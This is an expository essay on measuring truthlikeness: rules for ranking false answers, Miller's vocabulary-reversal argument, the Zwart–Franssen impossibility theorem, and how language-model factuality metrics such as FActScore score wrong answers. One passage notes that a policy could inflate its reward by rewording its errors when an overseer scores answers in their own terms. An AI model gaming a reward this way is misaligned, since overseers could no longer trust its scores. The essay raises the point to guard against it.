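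Mărginean discusses a similar pair of false answers, about the number of US states. "49" seems closer to the truth than "48 or 49", because it is more precise and the vaguer answer includes nothing better. All the rules except min agree. But if we compare "48 or 49" with "48", the vaguer answer does include something better, and the rules split:

| Rule | "48" | "48 or 49" | Closer to the truth |
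|---|---|---|---|
| Min | 2 | 1 | "48 or 49" |
| Max | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Min-max average | 2 | 1.5 | "48 or 49" |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | "48 or 49" |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | "48" |
| Min-sum | 2 | 2 | Tie |

The rules also disagree about whether "cold" or "cold or dry" is closer to the truth, an example of the dispute over false answers containing "or". Niiniluoto's min-sum favors "cold", which scores 4.5 in the table's version against 6 for "cold or dry". The average favors "cold or dry", with 1.83 against 2. Cevolani and Festa, in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, remark that both rules are based on similarity, so appealing to similarity can't settle the dispute.

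### When a false answer beats an empty truth

A trainer may want a nearly correct answer to earn more than a refusal to say anything. The average allows this, since the false answer "hot, rainy and still" has an average distance of 1, while the true answer "hot or not hot" has an average of 1.5. The false answer also beats some true answers with a little content, such as "hot or rainy", which averages about 1.17. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it beats "hot" as well, but this depends on the misprinted average, and the two tie when the correct figure is used.

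For plain lists of claims, the average places a false answer closer to the truth than an empty one exactly when it gets more features right than wrong. "Hot, rainy and still" meets this condition, with two features right and one wrong, but "cold" doesn't because its only claim is wrong.

The other rules differ on which false answers can beat an empty truth. Under min, none can. In the table's version of min-sum, "cold, dry and still" scores 3 and "hot or not hot" scores 6, so a policy would gain by replacing an honest non-answer with three falsehoods. Niiniluoto's scaled formula prevents this if b is less than 4/3 of a, the same limit that kept the three false answers in their intuitive order.

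### Whether a stronger truth is always closer

Popper held that if two answers are both true and one is logically stronger, the stronger one is closer to the truth. Min-sum always gives this ranking. The min of a true answer is 0, and making the answer stronger while keeping it true removes false possibilities, so the sum falls.

The average agrees for plain lists of true claims, since each extra truth removes a penalty of ½. It can disagree when an answer contains alternatives. For example, "hot or dry" averages 1.5, while the weaker "hot, dry or windy" averages about 1.43. A true answer can even score worse than an empty one. The answer "either all three of hot, rainy and windy hold, or at most one does" is true and rules out three possibilities, but those are the three with only one error. The remaining five have 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3 errors, so the average is 1.8.

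Some philosophers think this is enough to reject the average. Whether it is depends partly on how one weighs general principles against intuitions about particular cases. Popper and Miller trust the principles more, and the value of strength is central to Popper's view of science. Tichý starts from the cases and gives up principles that conflict with them. Niiniluoto adjusts each to fit the other, a method called reflective equilibrium.

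The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this last method to argue against Popper's principle. It starts with the false answer "between 10 and 20 planets" and repeatedly removes the lowest number until only "20 planets" is left. Each answer is stronger than the one before, and each seems further from the truth. Adding "8, or" to the front of every answer makes them all true, and Popper's principle then implies that they get closer to the truth as they get stronger. If we add "9, or" instead, the answers are false and still seem to get further from the truth. It would be odd for the trend to reverse with 8 but not with 9, so the encyclopedia concludes that the true answers also get further from the truth and that Popper's principle is false.

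A defender of Popper could reply that 8 is special because it is the true number. If strength has value only in true answers, a change from 9 to 8 can matter a great deal even though the numbers are adjacent. The objection to Popper should convince only someone who already thinks that a small change in an answer should make a small difference to its truthlikeness.

The argument also fits the average less well than one might expect. The table gives average distances for part of each series.

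| Range | Range alone (false) | "8, or" plus the range (true) | "9, or" plus the range (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 7 | 6.42 | 6.5 |
| 14 to 20 | 9 | 7.88 | 8 |
| 17 to 20 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 19 to 20 | 11.5 | 7.67 | 8 |
| 20 only | 12 | 6 | 6.5 |

Down to "17 to 20", the distances rise in all three columns, as the argument requires. After that, they keep rising for the range alone but fall in the other two columns. In the second column, the strongest answer, "8 or 20", is closest to the truth, because the true number is one of twelve possibilities in the first row and one of two in the last. So the average treats the two series with an added number alike, as the argument requires of a measure, but neither series gets steadily worse. Someone who accepts the argument in full has reason both to reject Popper's principle and to doubt the average. The only conclusion in the encyclopedia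 is that the argument removes one objection to averaging.

### Is there a right rule?

Schurz and Weingartner think the extension problem is the main defect of the likeness approach. Even if everyone agreed on the distances between complete answers, there would be many rules for extending those distances to incomplete answers. They write that there is "apparently no objective way to decide between them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

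In the same 2010 paper, Schurz and Weingartner contrast accounts that represent a theory as a set of alternative situations with those, like their own, that represent it as a set of parts. Scoring the parts avoids this problem but requires a similar choice about how much a claim joined by "or" should count. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, finds that theories based on content alone also leave truthlikeness underdetermined.

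In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that rival rules share some principles, so it would be a mistake to conclude from their variety that there is no coherent notion to define. Oddie proposes two such principles and later extends them to stated probabilities.

The first, Weak Proximity, requires that the closest complete answer that an answer leaves open be at least as close to the truth as the original answer. For example, "nine planets" must be at least as close as "nine or ten planets". All six rules satisfy this.

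Under the second principle, Substitution, replacing one possibility in an answer with another that is equally far from the truth must leave the answer's distance unchanged, and replacing it with a closer one must reduce that distance. Of the six rules, the average, the sum and min-sum satisfy both parts. Min, max and the min-max average satisfy the first but violate the second, as "9, 10 or 20" and "9, 19 or 20" showed. The symmetric-difference measure also violates the second part, because replacing "ten billion planets" with "ten planets" does not change the distance it assigns.

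Together, the principles settle some comparisons without the overseer having to choose a rule. "Nine planets" is at least as close to the truth as "nine or ten", by Weak Proximity. "Nine or ten" is closer than "nine or nine billion", by Substitution. So "nine" is closer than "nine or nine billion", and this holds whether the overseer uses the average or min-sum.

The principles don't settle the dispute over "cold and dry" and "cold, dry and still". Substitution applies only when two answers leave the same number of possibilities open. Weak Proximity compares "cold and dry" with its best possibility, "cold, dry and windy", but not with its worst, "cold, dry and still". One could add the mirror-image principle that an answer is at least as close to the truth as the worst possibility it leaves open. "Cold and dry" could then never rank below "cold, dry and still". But the same principle would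 forbid ranking "seven or nine planets" below "nine planets", since seven and nine are both off by one. Anyone who thinks the vaguer answer about the planets is worse has to reject the new principle and find another reason for ranking "cold and dry" first.

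## Formal objections: choice of vocabulary, and content against likeness

Any measure that counts errors depends on which features it treats as basic. In 1974 David Miller showed that choosing different basic features can reverse which of two answers has fewer errors. In *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*, Zwart and Franssen (2007) separately object that no fair procedure can combine a preference for informative answers with a preference for accurate ones into a single ranking.

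### Hot, minnesotan and arizonan

Miller kept "hot" from Tichý's weather example and replaced "rainy" and "windy" with two new terms. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary distinguishes the same eight situations as the old one.

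Suppose again that it is hot, rainy and windy. In Miller's vocabulary, it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The table translates three false answers.

| Tichý's vocabulary | Errors | Miller's vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan and not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan and arizonan | 1 |

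The first answer is wrong only about the temperature, but both of Miller's new features depend on the temperature, so it makes three mistakes in the new vocabulary. The last answer is wrong about everything in the original vocabulary but makes only one mistake in the new one, because cold, dry weather is minnesotan and cold, still weather is arizonan, and the actual weather is both.

Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, lists all eight situations in both vocabularies, and only these two counts change. This still affects 11 of the 21 pairs formed by the seven false complete answers. Changing the vocabulary reverses the ranking of seven pairs, and in the other four it turns a tie into a preference or a preference into a tie.

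Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, because each can be defined in terms of the other. "Minnesotan" may seem an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's vocabulary would regard "rainy" as the compound. The weather is rainy if and only if "hot" and "minnesotan" are both true or both false, and "windy" has the same relation to "hot" and "arizonan".

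The problem affects all six rules for incomplete answers, since they start from distances between complete answers. It also affects the repaired versions of Popper's approach. Schurz and Weingartner's score for "cold, rainy and windy" falls from 1 to −3 in Miller's vocabulary (before dividing by three), while the score for "cold, dry and still" rises from −3 to 1. Popper's original definition and the symmetric difference avoid the problem because they depend only on which situations an answer leaves open, but neither can rank one false complete answer above another.

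We can swap the descriptions of any two false complete answers and leave the other six unchanged. The new descriptions define three new features, just as Miller's do, and any measure that counts errors will now give each answer the other's old score. A measure that ranks answers the same way in every vocabulary must therefore rank these two equally, so placing one above the other requires favouring some vocabularies over others.

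### The same reversal with numbers

In 1975 Miller extended the argument to numerical predictions. Suppose a hotel has 10 single rooms, 10 double rooms and no others. Answer A gives 11 singles and 11 doubles, and answer B gives 12 singles and 8 doubles. If we measure error by the numbers of singles and doubles, A is off by one on each and B is off by two.

Let u = x + y be the total number of rooms and v = x + 2y be the number of guests the hotel can sleep.

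| | Singles (x) | Doubles (y) | Rooms (u) | Guests (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Answer A | 11 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Answer B | 12 | 8 | 20 | 28 |

A is closer on both x and y, but B is closer on both u and v, with errors of 0 and 2 against A's 2 and 3. Again, each pair of quantities defines the other, since x = 2u − v and y = v − u. The order reverses because A's values for x and y are both too high, so their errors add up in u and v, while B's errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel.

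Popper published a similar example, in which the formulas have the same form in both directions: x = q − 2p and y = 2q − 3p, and conversely p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x. Neither pair has simpler definitions, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one. Eyre recounts in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (2023) that Popper was tempted to say that "physics is tottering". He didn't believe it, but he knew of no general way to avoid the problem.

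The method reverses many comparisons, but not all. If B had given 12 singles and 12 doubles, its errors would be exactly twice A's, and would stay twice A's in any quantities made by adding or subtracting multiples of x and y. When neither answer's errors are a fixed multiple of the other's, we can always find two such quantities that make the worse answer look better. Questions about a single number are safer. For example, "nine planets" stays closer to eight than "nine billion" on any scale that keeps the numbers in order.

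Fitelson's *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2011) extends Miller's argument to stated probabilities. Assigning probability 1/2 to a statement and 1/4 to its denial is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. A standard measure of inaccuracy adds the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth values, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. On this measure, the coherent pair 5/8 and 3/8 is more accurate whether the statement is true or false. Fitelson constructs two other quantities, definable from the original two and vice versa. When accuracy is measured on these instead, the incoherent pair is more accurate in both cases.

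Fitelson thinks the best reply is that an estimate of one quantity need not commit a person to the corresponding estimate of another. For example, if estimates are averages over what might be true, they do not carry over through the nonlinear formulas this construction needs. But they do carry over through linear formulas. Anyone whose average estimates are 12 singles and 8 doubles must also expect 20 rooms and 28 guests, so the reply does not help with the hotel example.

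### Weighting errors by their uncertainty

Eyre's solution to the numerical version, which the statistician I. J. Good had sketched in 1975, is to assess the errors together. Scientists report measurements with uncertainties, which change when the measurements are expressed in different variables. If the uncertainties in x and y are equal and independent, those in u and v are strongly correlated, because both totals contain x and y. An answer that is too high on both totals may be only slightly wrong about the rooms, and its penalty should reflect this.

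With equal and independent uncertainties in x and y, the penalty is

(error in x)² + (error in y)²

which is 2 for A and 8 for B. Translating the uncertainties along with the numbers turns the formula into

5 × (error in u)² − 6 × (error in u) × (error in v) + 2 × (error in v)²

For A this is 20 − 36 + 18 = 2, and for B it is 8. Both penalties are unchanged, so A is closer in both vocabularies. Eyre proves that this always works for linear changes of variable when the errors follow a bell curve, and argues that it extends to other cases. The later paper replaces the weather features with numbers and gets the same penalties for Tichý's and Miller's versions, so "cold, rainy and windy" again ranks ahead.

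But the result depends on the initial assumptions about uncertainty. If the errors in u and v are instead equal and independent, the penalties are 13 for A and 4 for B, and B is closer in both vocabularies. Eyre acknowledges that a different choice would reverse the weather ranking too. The solution therefore replaces a choice of vocabulary with a choice about uncertainty. This is progress for a laboratory instrument, because repeated measurements can show how its errors vary together.

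This approach helps less when the correct answer is exact, such as the number of rooms in a hotel. Eyre accepts that the ranking fails when prediction and observation are both exact, but considers this case irrelevant to science because scientific work always involves uncertainty. A trainer could instead use the typical pattern of errors in the policy's answers, but that pattern changes during training, so the ranking of a given pair could change too.

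Barnes, in *The language dependence of accuracy*, accepts Miller's numerical result and compares false theories by how far they count as knowledge instead of by their accuracy. How far a theory counts as knowledge depends mainly on the soundness of the measurement procedure behind it, and translating a result into other quantities does not make that procedure less sound. An overseer could similarly judge how a policy reached its answer, but this would not reveal which of two bad guesses is nearer the truth.

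### Are some features more natural?

A more traditional reply is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" correspond to real divisions in nature and that Miller's terms are gerrymandered. The philosopher David Armstrong held that only some predicates pick out universals, the properties that different things really share, and that developed science has to discover which ones do. On this view, our best guide to universals is the basic terms of fundamental physics.

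That would certainly exclude "minnesotan", but it would probably exclude "rainy" as well, since the basic terms of physics are more like "mass" or "electron". A trainer scoring weather answers needs a less demanding standard of naturalness, and several vocabularies may meet it. In the hotel example, it is as ordinary to count singles and doubles as it is to count rooms and guests. Classical mechanics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, can take either mass and position or mass and momentum as basic, and neither choice is gerrymandered.

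The encyclopedia also considers the objection that we could never estimate closeness to the truth if we had to discover the right features first. Suppose an overseer learns only that it is rainy. In Tichý's vocabulary, "cold, rainy and windy" must then be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two answers differ only about rain. This doesn't follow in Miller's vocabulary, where "cold, rainy and windy" makes three errors and the other answer makes two if the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy.

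An overseer with evidence about which features are genuine, such as which ones enter into causal relations, could answer this objection by giving each vocabulary a probability and averaging the distances. If the only candidate vocabularies are Tichý's, with probability p, and Miller's, with probability 1 − p, the expected distances are 3 − 2p for "cold, rainy and windy" and 1 + 2p for "cold, dry and still". The first answer is closer whenever p is more than one half, so the overseer can rank this pair without being certain which vocabulary is right. Someone still has to list the candidate vocabularies and supply their probabilities.

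### Do the two vocabularies describe the same things?

Tichý replied in 1978 that "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" do not express the same proposition. If he is right, the translation changes the answer, so Miller has not given one answer two different scores.

The encyclopedia presents Oddie's argument for this view as a short proof. Two situations are adjacent if they differ in exactly one basic feature. In Tichý's framework, "hot, rainy and windy" is adjacent to "cold, rainy and windy". In Miller's, "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" is not adjacent to "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", since they differ in all three features. If both of Miller's descriptions were correct translations of Tichý's, the same two situations would be both adjacent and not adjacent, so at least one translation is wrong.

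An obvious objection is that Miller's definitions make the translations correct by stipulation. Defenders of the proof reply that if "minnesotan" is an abbreviation in Tichý's vocabulary, we should expand it before counting errors, and if it is a basic term in a different vocabulary, it belongs to a different space of possibilities. Kit Fine has endorsed a response of this kind within a theory that explains truth by what makes statements true. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller’s Argument*, also defends the view that truthlikeness depends on concepts, and thinks Miller's argument depends on how we understand meaning, translation and equivalence.

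The proof needs the premise that adjacency is part of what makes a possibility the one it is. A critic can reply that adjacency belongs only to how we describe the possibility, in which case the proof shows only that the descriptions differ. The premise also leads to odd results outside the weather example. One person might be told that a hotel has 12 singles and 8 doubles, and another that its singles and doubles make 20 rooms for 28 guests. Both can answer all the same questions about the hotel, yet the premise implies that they have been told different things, which is hard to believe.

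Even if the reply works, it makes theories difficult to compare. Two groups of researchers could study the same weather and reach the conclusions "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan". The first conclusion counts as close to the truth and the second as far from it, though both groups expect the same conditions. The encyclopedia concludes that to avoid this, a realist has to say that some frameworks really are better than others, which Tichý's reply was meant to make unnecessary.

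Peter Gärdenfors's work on conceptual spaces offers a possible test for choosing between vocabularies. He proposes that a natural property occupies a convex region of a space of qualities, so anything between two things that have the property has it too. "Minnesotan" fails this test in Tichý's space, because the route from "hot, rainy and windy" to "cold, dry and windy" passes through "cold, rainy and windy", which isn't minnesotan. But "rainy" fails in Miller's space for the same reason. The test favours "rainy" only if we have independent evidence for Tichý's space, for instance from how people perceive similarity and use words.

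### Closeness for a purpose

A more modest reply accepts that closeness depends on a framework but denies that this makes closeness useless. Zwart and Franssen cite Zwart's earlier conclusion that Miller showed likeness to be relative, not meaningless. Similarly, a passenger may be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the station, and both speeds are objective once we say what they are relative to.

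This still leaves the choice of framework open. Northcott (2004), in *Approximate truth and causal strength in science*, argues that logic can't settle it, because two errors that are equally serious logically can affect a theory's quality very differently. Northcott therefore weights errors by the strength of the causes they concern. Northcott (2013), in *Verisimilitude*, builds on this by defining a model as approximately true if it accurately captures the strengths of the causes in a particular situation.

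Causes can break the symmetry between Tichý's and Miller's vocabularies. Suppose the question is why a road flooded. Rain floods roads, and if the air cools while the rain continues, the weather stops being minnesotan but the water stays on the road. A model that is right about the rain is therefore more useful here than one that is right about whether the weather is minnesotan but wrong about the rain.

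This approach gives no single ranking of the two answers about the hotel, which seems right. B is closer on the number of guests, which determines how many breakfasts to prepare, while A is closer on the number of doubles, which determines how many double mattresses to buy. Northcott accepts the general consequence that science as a whole does not get nearer to the truth, and that only particular models do, about the particular things they explain. For a realist like Popper, that is a large concession. A trainer can accept it more easily, since each training question is already about something in particular, but the causal definition is of little help when the question is about a bare fact and there is no indication of what the answer is for.

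### Content and likeness as two voters

Once we choose a vocabulary, we can count the errors in each complete answer, but we still have to decide how to balance accuracy against informativeness when an answer leaves several possibilities open. Zwart and Franssen treat these two aims as voters and ask whether any fair voting procedure could combine them.

The content voter ranks answer A at least as high as answer B if B also leaves open every false possibility that A leaves open. When closeness is a count of errors, the likeness voter follows Hilpinen's rule, which ranks A at least as high as B if A's best and worst possibilities are at least as close to the truth as B's best and worst, respectively.

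Content and likeness rank true answers fairly similarly but often rank false ones differently. Suppose that the truth is "p and q". Content ranks "not p and not q" above "not p or not q", because the first leaves open one false possibility and the second leaves open three. Likeness ranks them the other way round, because both answers have the same worst possibility, with two errors, but the best possibility that "not p or not q" leaves open has only one error. Zwart and Franssen prove that in every direct conflict, the answer with more content is false and the two answers share the same worst possibilities.

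The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no procedure for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zwart and Franssen adapt these conditions to truthlikeness:

- Unanimity: if content and likeness both rank A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on any third answer.
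- Non-dictatorship: neither voter gets its way in every case where it has a preference.

They also require the procedure to use only the two voters' rankings. If two pairs of answers get the same pattern of votes, the procedure must treat both pairs the same way, whatever the answers are about.

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes that voters can submit any combination of rankings, and some combinations of rankings by content and likeness are impossible. For example, if the ranking of three answers by likeness is C, A, B, their ranking by content can't be A, B, C. Zwart and Franssen therefore had to prove a new theorem using only combinations that actually occur. It also concludes that any procedure that satisfies unanimity and independence makes either content or likeness a dictator.

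### Why one voter always wins

Three answers about the weather are enough to show how the proof starts. Ignore the wind, and suppose that it is hot and rainy.

| Answer | Errors in each situation left open | Rank by content | Rank by likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and dry | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cold or rainy | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cold or dry | 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the procedure settles direct conflicts by declaring a tie. The voters disagree about how "cold and dry" compares with "cold or rainy" and with "cold or dry", so it ties with both. Then "cold or rainy" and "cold or dry" must tie with each other. But both voters prefer "cold or rainy", so unanimity requires the procedure to rank it higher. Ties are therefore impossible, and the procedure has to settle every direct conflict in favor of the same voter.

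The voter that wins the conflicts also wins when the other is indifferent. Suppose that content wins the conflicts, and consider the answers "hot and rainy, or cold and dry", "cold" and "hot or not hot". Both voters prefer the first to "cold", so it ranks above "cold" overall. Content prefers "cold" to "hot or not hot" and likeness prefers the reverse, so "cold" ranks above "hot or not hot". The first answer must therefore also rank above "hot or not hot", as content prefers, although likeness is indifferent between those two because each includes the truth and the worst case. Content is thus a dictator, and a parallel argument shows that likeness is one if it wins the conflicts.

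The independence condition is connected to vocabulary. Adding a new basic feature to a framework creates new possible answers, and ideally the old answers keep their ranking. The likeness definitions that Zwart and Franssen consider all preserve strict rankings when the framework grows, but the symmetric-difference definitions of Miller and Kuipers can lose some. With only temperature and rain in the framework, "hot and rainy" is the complete truth and ranks above "cold and dry". Once we add wind, "hot and rainy" leaves open a false possibility, "hot, rainy and still", that "cold and dry" excludes. If we compare the possibilities themselves instead of counting them, neither answer now ranks above the other, although "hot and rainy" is true and "cold and dry" is wrong on both points.

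None of the eight definitions that Zwart reviewed reverses a ranking when the framework grows, so adding features is generally safer than replacing them. But this applies to independent features. If someone adds "minnesotan" and "arizonan" to a checklist of "hot", "rainy" and "windy", all three answers in Miller's example have three errors out of five. Overlapping items change the weights of the original features, even unintentionally.

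### Ways around the theorem

Zwart and Franssen see two ways to respond. One is to conclude that truthlikeness combines two incompatible ideas and to keep only content or only likeness. The other, which Popper had suggested after the original definition failed, is to judge the answers by the problem at hand. Suppose a classroom has 21 students, all female. "20 students" seems closer to the truth than "19 students". But "19 students, all female" may be better than "20 students, all male", depending on why someone wants to know.

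Some existing definitions already have a dictator, a criterion whose ranking overrides the other's. Burger and Heidema rank answers by likeness and use content for some of the pairs that likeness leaves unranked. Zwart's definition ranks by content first and uses likeness for the remaining pairs. A trainer could adopt either order, though starting with content would bring back the child's play objection.

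Numerical measures avoid the theorem only by breaking one of its conditions. In Niiniluoto's min-sum measure, the smallest distance is related to likeness and the sum to content. With a and b again as their weights, the scaled distances for the three answers in the table are:

- "Cold and dry": a + b/2
- "Cold or rainy": 3b/4
- "Cold or dry": a/2 + b

If a is 1 and b is 2, the distances are 2 for "cold and dry", 1.5 for "cold or rainy" and 2.5 for "cold or dry". "Cold and dry" therefore loses to "cold or rainy", as likeness requires, but beats "cold or dry", as content requires. The pattern of votes is the same in both conflicts and only the sizes of the distances differ, so the measure breaks the rule that the same pattern must be treated the same way. Zwart and Franssen state, without giving the proof, that if the weights make min-sum follow this rule, the sum becomes the dictator and content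 prevails over likeness.

This seems an acceptable solution for a trainer who needs a numerical score anyway, since a large gain in accuracy should be able to outweigh a small loss of content. But when accuracy and content conflict, the weights determine which answer scores higher, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose them.

The average escapes differently, by violating unanimity. In the weather example with three features, the true answer "either all three of hot, rainy and windy hold, or at most one does" does better than the false answer "not all three hold" on both content and likeness. It does better on content because it leaves open fewer false possibilities, and on likeness because it includes the truth and its worst case is no worse. But the average distance is 1.8 for the true answer and about 1.71 for the false one, so the average ranks the false answer higher even though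 both criteria favour the true one.

Schurz and Weingartner reply in their 2010 paper that the theorem's content ranking does not represent Popper's idea of content, because it violates four basic intuitions behind that idea. They find that content and likeness agree when an answer is treated as a set of parts instead of a set of possibilities. "Cold and dry" then has two false parts, while "cold or dry" has a single, weaker one that follows from either. On this view "cold or dry" is plainly better, and content does not favor the other answer, since additional content improves an answer only if it is true. This answers the theorem but not Miller's argument, because the parts still depend on the vocabulary.

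Oddie (2013) also rejects Zwart and Franssen's definitions of the two camps because they leave out the standard examples of each. The average, for example, is a leading likeness measure, yet it overrules the likeness voter. Using different definitions, Oddie proves that the content, consequence and likeness approaches are compatible, "but only just". Adding the demands of either content or consequences to a strong version of the likeness approach trivialises truthlikeness, which was the defect of Popper's definition. Oddie disagrees with Zwart and Franssen about what the theorem covers, but his result has a similar practical implication, which is that a measure cannot meet all the demands of each approach and still rank false answers usefully.

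### Fixing a vocabulary for a reward

Miller's argument does not prevent a training program from ranking false answers. A program that scores answers has to use some list of features, and once its designer has fixed the list, the weights and a rule for incomplete answers, every pair of answers gets a definite ranking. Another designer's program can still rank the same pair the opposite way. If one team counts singles and doubles and another counts rooms and guests, the first will train its policy to prefer answer A and the second to prefer answer B, even though neither has miscalculated.

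The overseer must also apply the list to every answer in the same way, regardless of wording. If it scores each answer in the answer's own terms, "12 singles and 8 doubles" gets two numbers wrong, while "20 rooms for 28 guests" gets only one wrong, although both describe the same hotel. A policy could then raise its reward by rewording its errors. Translating every answer into one vocabulary before scoring prevents this, although for long answers the score also depends on how the overseer splits the text into claims.

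One cautious approach is to use several reasonable vocabularies and keep only the comparisons on which they do not conflict. In *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, Fine (2019) defends Popper's definition in a similar spirit, as a Pareto criterion, which prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If the respects are Tichý's and Miller's vocabularies, ten of the 21 pairs of false weather answers get a label, four are ties and seven have to be discarded. The discarded pairs include "cold, rainy and windy" against "cold, dry and still", which seems the easiest comparison of all. Few trainers would give it up to accommodate terms like "minnesotan", so they need a reason for excluding Miller's vocabulary.

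Such reasons exist, but they come from outside the formal theory. The person asking may have named the features, or may need the answer for a decision that depends on only some features. If a customer asks how many guests a hotel can sleep, the trainer has a good reason to score the number of guests and prefer B. If the customer only says "tell me about the rooms", the trainer has to guess what the customer wants to know, and the label on the pair can be no better than that guess.

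## How wrongness is scored in language-model tasks

AI researchers usually avoid the problem of choosing features by picking tasks where the features seem obvious, then writing a formula for each task. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, did this for four tasks to test whether language models can tell less wrong answers from more wrong ones. Each formula scores an answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning closer to correct. The researchers call the formulas proxies and acknowledge their imperfection. Most of the formulas need the correct answer or a trusted reference text, so they can be used to check an overseer's rankings but can't replace the overseer on questions nobody has answered.

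### Blanks, routes and plausible statements

In one of the tasks, the model fills three blanks with names that have to fit together. The score is

number of blanks filled correctly / 3

so a wrong answer gets 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose the blanks are a film, its director and the director's birthplace, and the correct answer is "*Jaws*, Steven Spielberg, Cincinnati". "*Jaws*, Steven Spielberg, Cleveland" scores 2/3.

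This score replaces Tichý's count of errors with a count of correct features, divided by the total number of features. It ignores how wrong each blank is, so "Tokyo" would score the same as "Cleveland", which is at least in the right state. It also ignores how the blanks depend on each other. "*Jaws*, George Lucas, Modesto" gets the director wrong but correctly gives Lucas's birthplace, and it scores only 1/3. "*Jaws*, George Lucas, Cincinnati" also gets Lucas's birthplace wrong, yet it scores 2/3.

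Another task asks for the shortest route between two points in a network whose links have lengths. The score is

1 − (length of the answer's route − shortest length) / (worst length − shortest length)

where the worst length is that of the longest route that visits no point twice. If the shortest route has length 5 and the worst has length 15, a route of length 8 scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 and a route of length 11 scores 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

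Like Schurz's score for numerical claims, this score depends on the range of possible values. If one very long link raised the worst length to 105, the same two routes would score 0.97 and 0.94. Their order would be unchanged, but a trainer who keeps only pairs with a clear gap in score might discard this pair.

The formula also doesn't account for which links a route uses. The route of length 11 might follow the shortest route most of the way and then make a bad detour, while the route of length 8 might share no links with the shortest route. The route of length 8 is still better for a traveller, but someone judging how close the model came to solving the problem might prefer the route of length 11.

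For multiple-choice questions about common sense, Yao and colleagues use Vera, a separate model that estimates how plausible a statement is. If Vera gives two wrong options 0.35 and 0.10, the first counts as less wrong. This score resembles a probability more than any account of truthlikeness, because the correct answer does not appear in the formula. As with any probability, a vague or empty statement can score higher than a precise near miss. That matters less when all the options are about equally specific.

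### The share of supported claims

The fourth task is to write a short biography, which Yao and colleagues score with FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits the text into short claims, and a checker looks for support for each one in Wikipedia. The score is

supported claims / all claims in the text

so a biography with four supported claims and one unsupported claim gets 4/5. VeriScore, a successor from 2024, extracts only claims that someone could verify and checks them with a web search.

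Like the accounts that keep only an answer's relevant consequences, FActScore scores a text by its parts. Those accounts subtract errors from truths and compare the result with everything the question asks about, whereas FActScore divides the number of true claims by the total number of claims in the text. Omissions therefore don't lower the score, and any entirely true text scores 1. In the weather example, "hot" would score the same as "hot, rainy and windy". *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that training for this share of true claims tends to produce shorter and less detailed answers.

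Researchers have tried to correct this by adding a measure of recall, or how much of what it should contain a text actually contains. The usual version sets a target number of supported claims, K:

- precision = supported claims / all claims
- recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K is 20, a text whose only claim is true scores about 0.10 instead of 1, and a text with 12 supported claims out of 24 scores about 0.55. But the choice of K is fairly arbitrary. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) set K to the median number of claims that a group of models made, and found that changing the group could move the same text's score by more than 0.1.

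*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of facts that a good answer should contain, and can weight each fact by its importance. Suppose the list for a biography contains the person's profession, with weight 3, and birthplace and birth year, with weight 1 each. A text that gets only the profession right has a recall of 1/3 without the weights and 3/5 with them. This is much closer to what philosophers mean by truthlikeness, because the list provides the same framework for every answer. However, someone has to draw up the list and choose the weights.

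### Splitting one claim into several

The share of supported claims depends on how the splitter divides the text. For example, the false claim in the biography that scored 4/5 might be "she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1950", about someone who never won a Nobel Prize. A splitter could turn this into three claims: that she won a Nobel Prize, that she won it in chemistry, and that she won it in 1950. All three are false, so the score falls to 4/7, although the text is the same. If she won the chemistry prize, but in 1951, the same split gives two true claims and one false one, and the score rises from 4/5 to 6/7.

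Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured the effect of changing the splitting method. They applied each method to the same texts, which were biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. The table shows results for four of the methods, averaged over the 12 models.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
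| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with examples based on Russell's theory | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1% |

Most of the gap between 24.1% and 35.3% comes from the parser, which splits sentences into claims poorly. About 14% of its claims do not follow from the original sentence, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other methods are within about two points of each other, and two of them tie even though one produces more than twice as many claims as the other.

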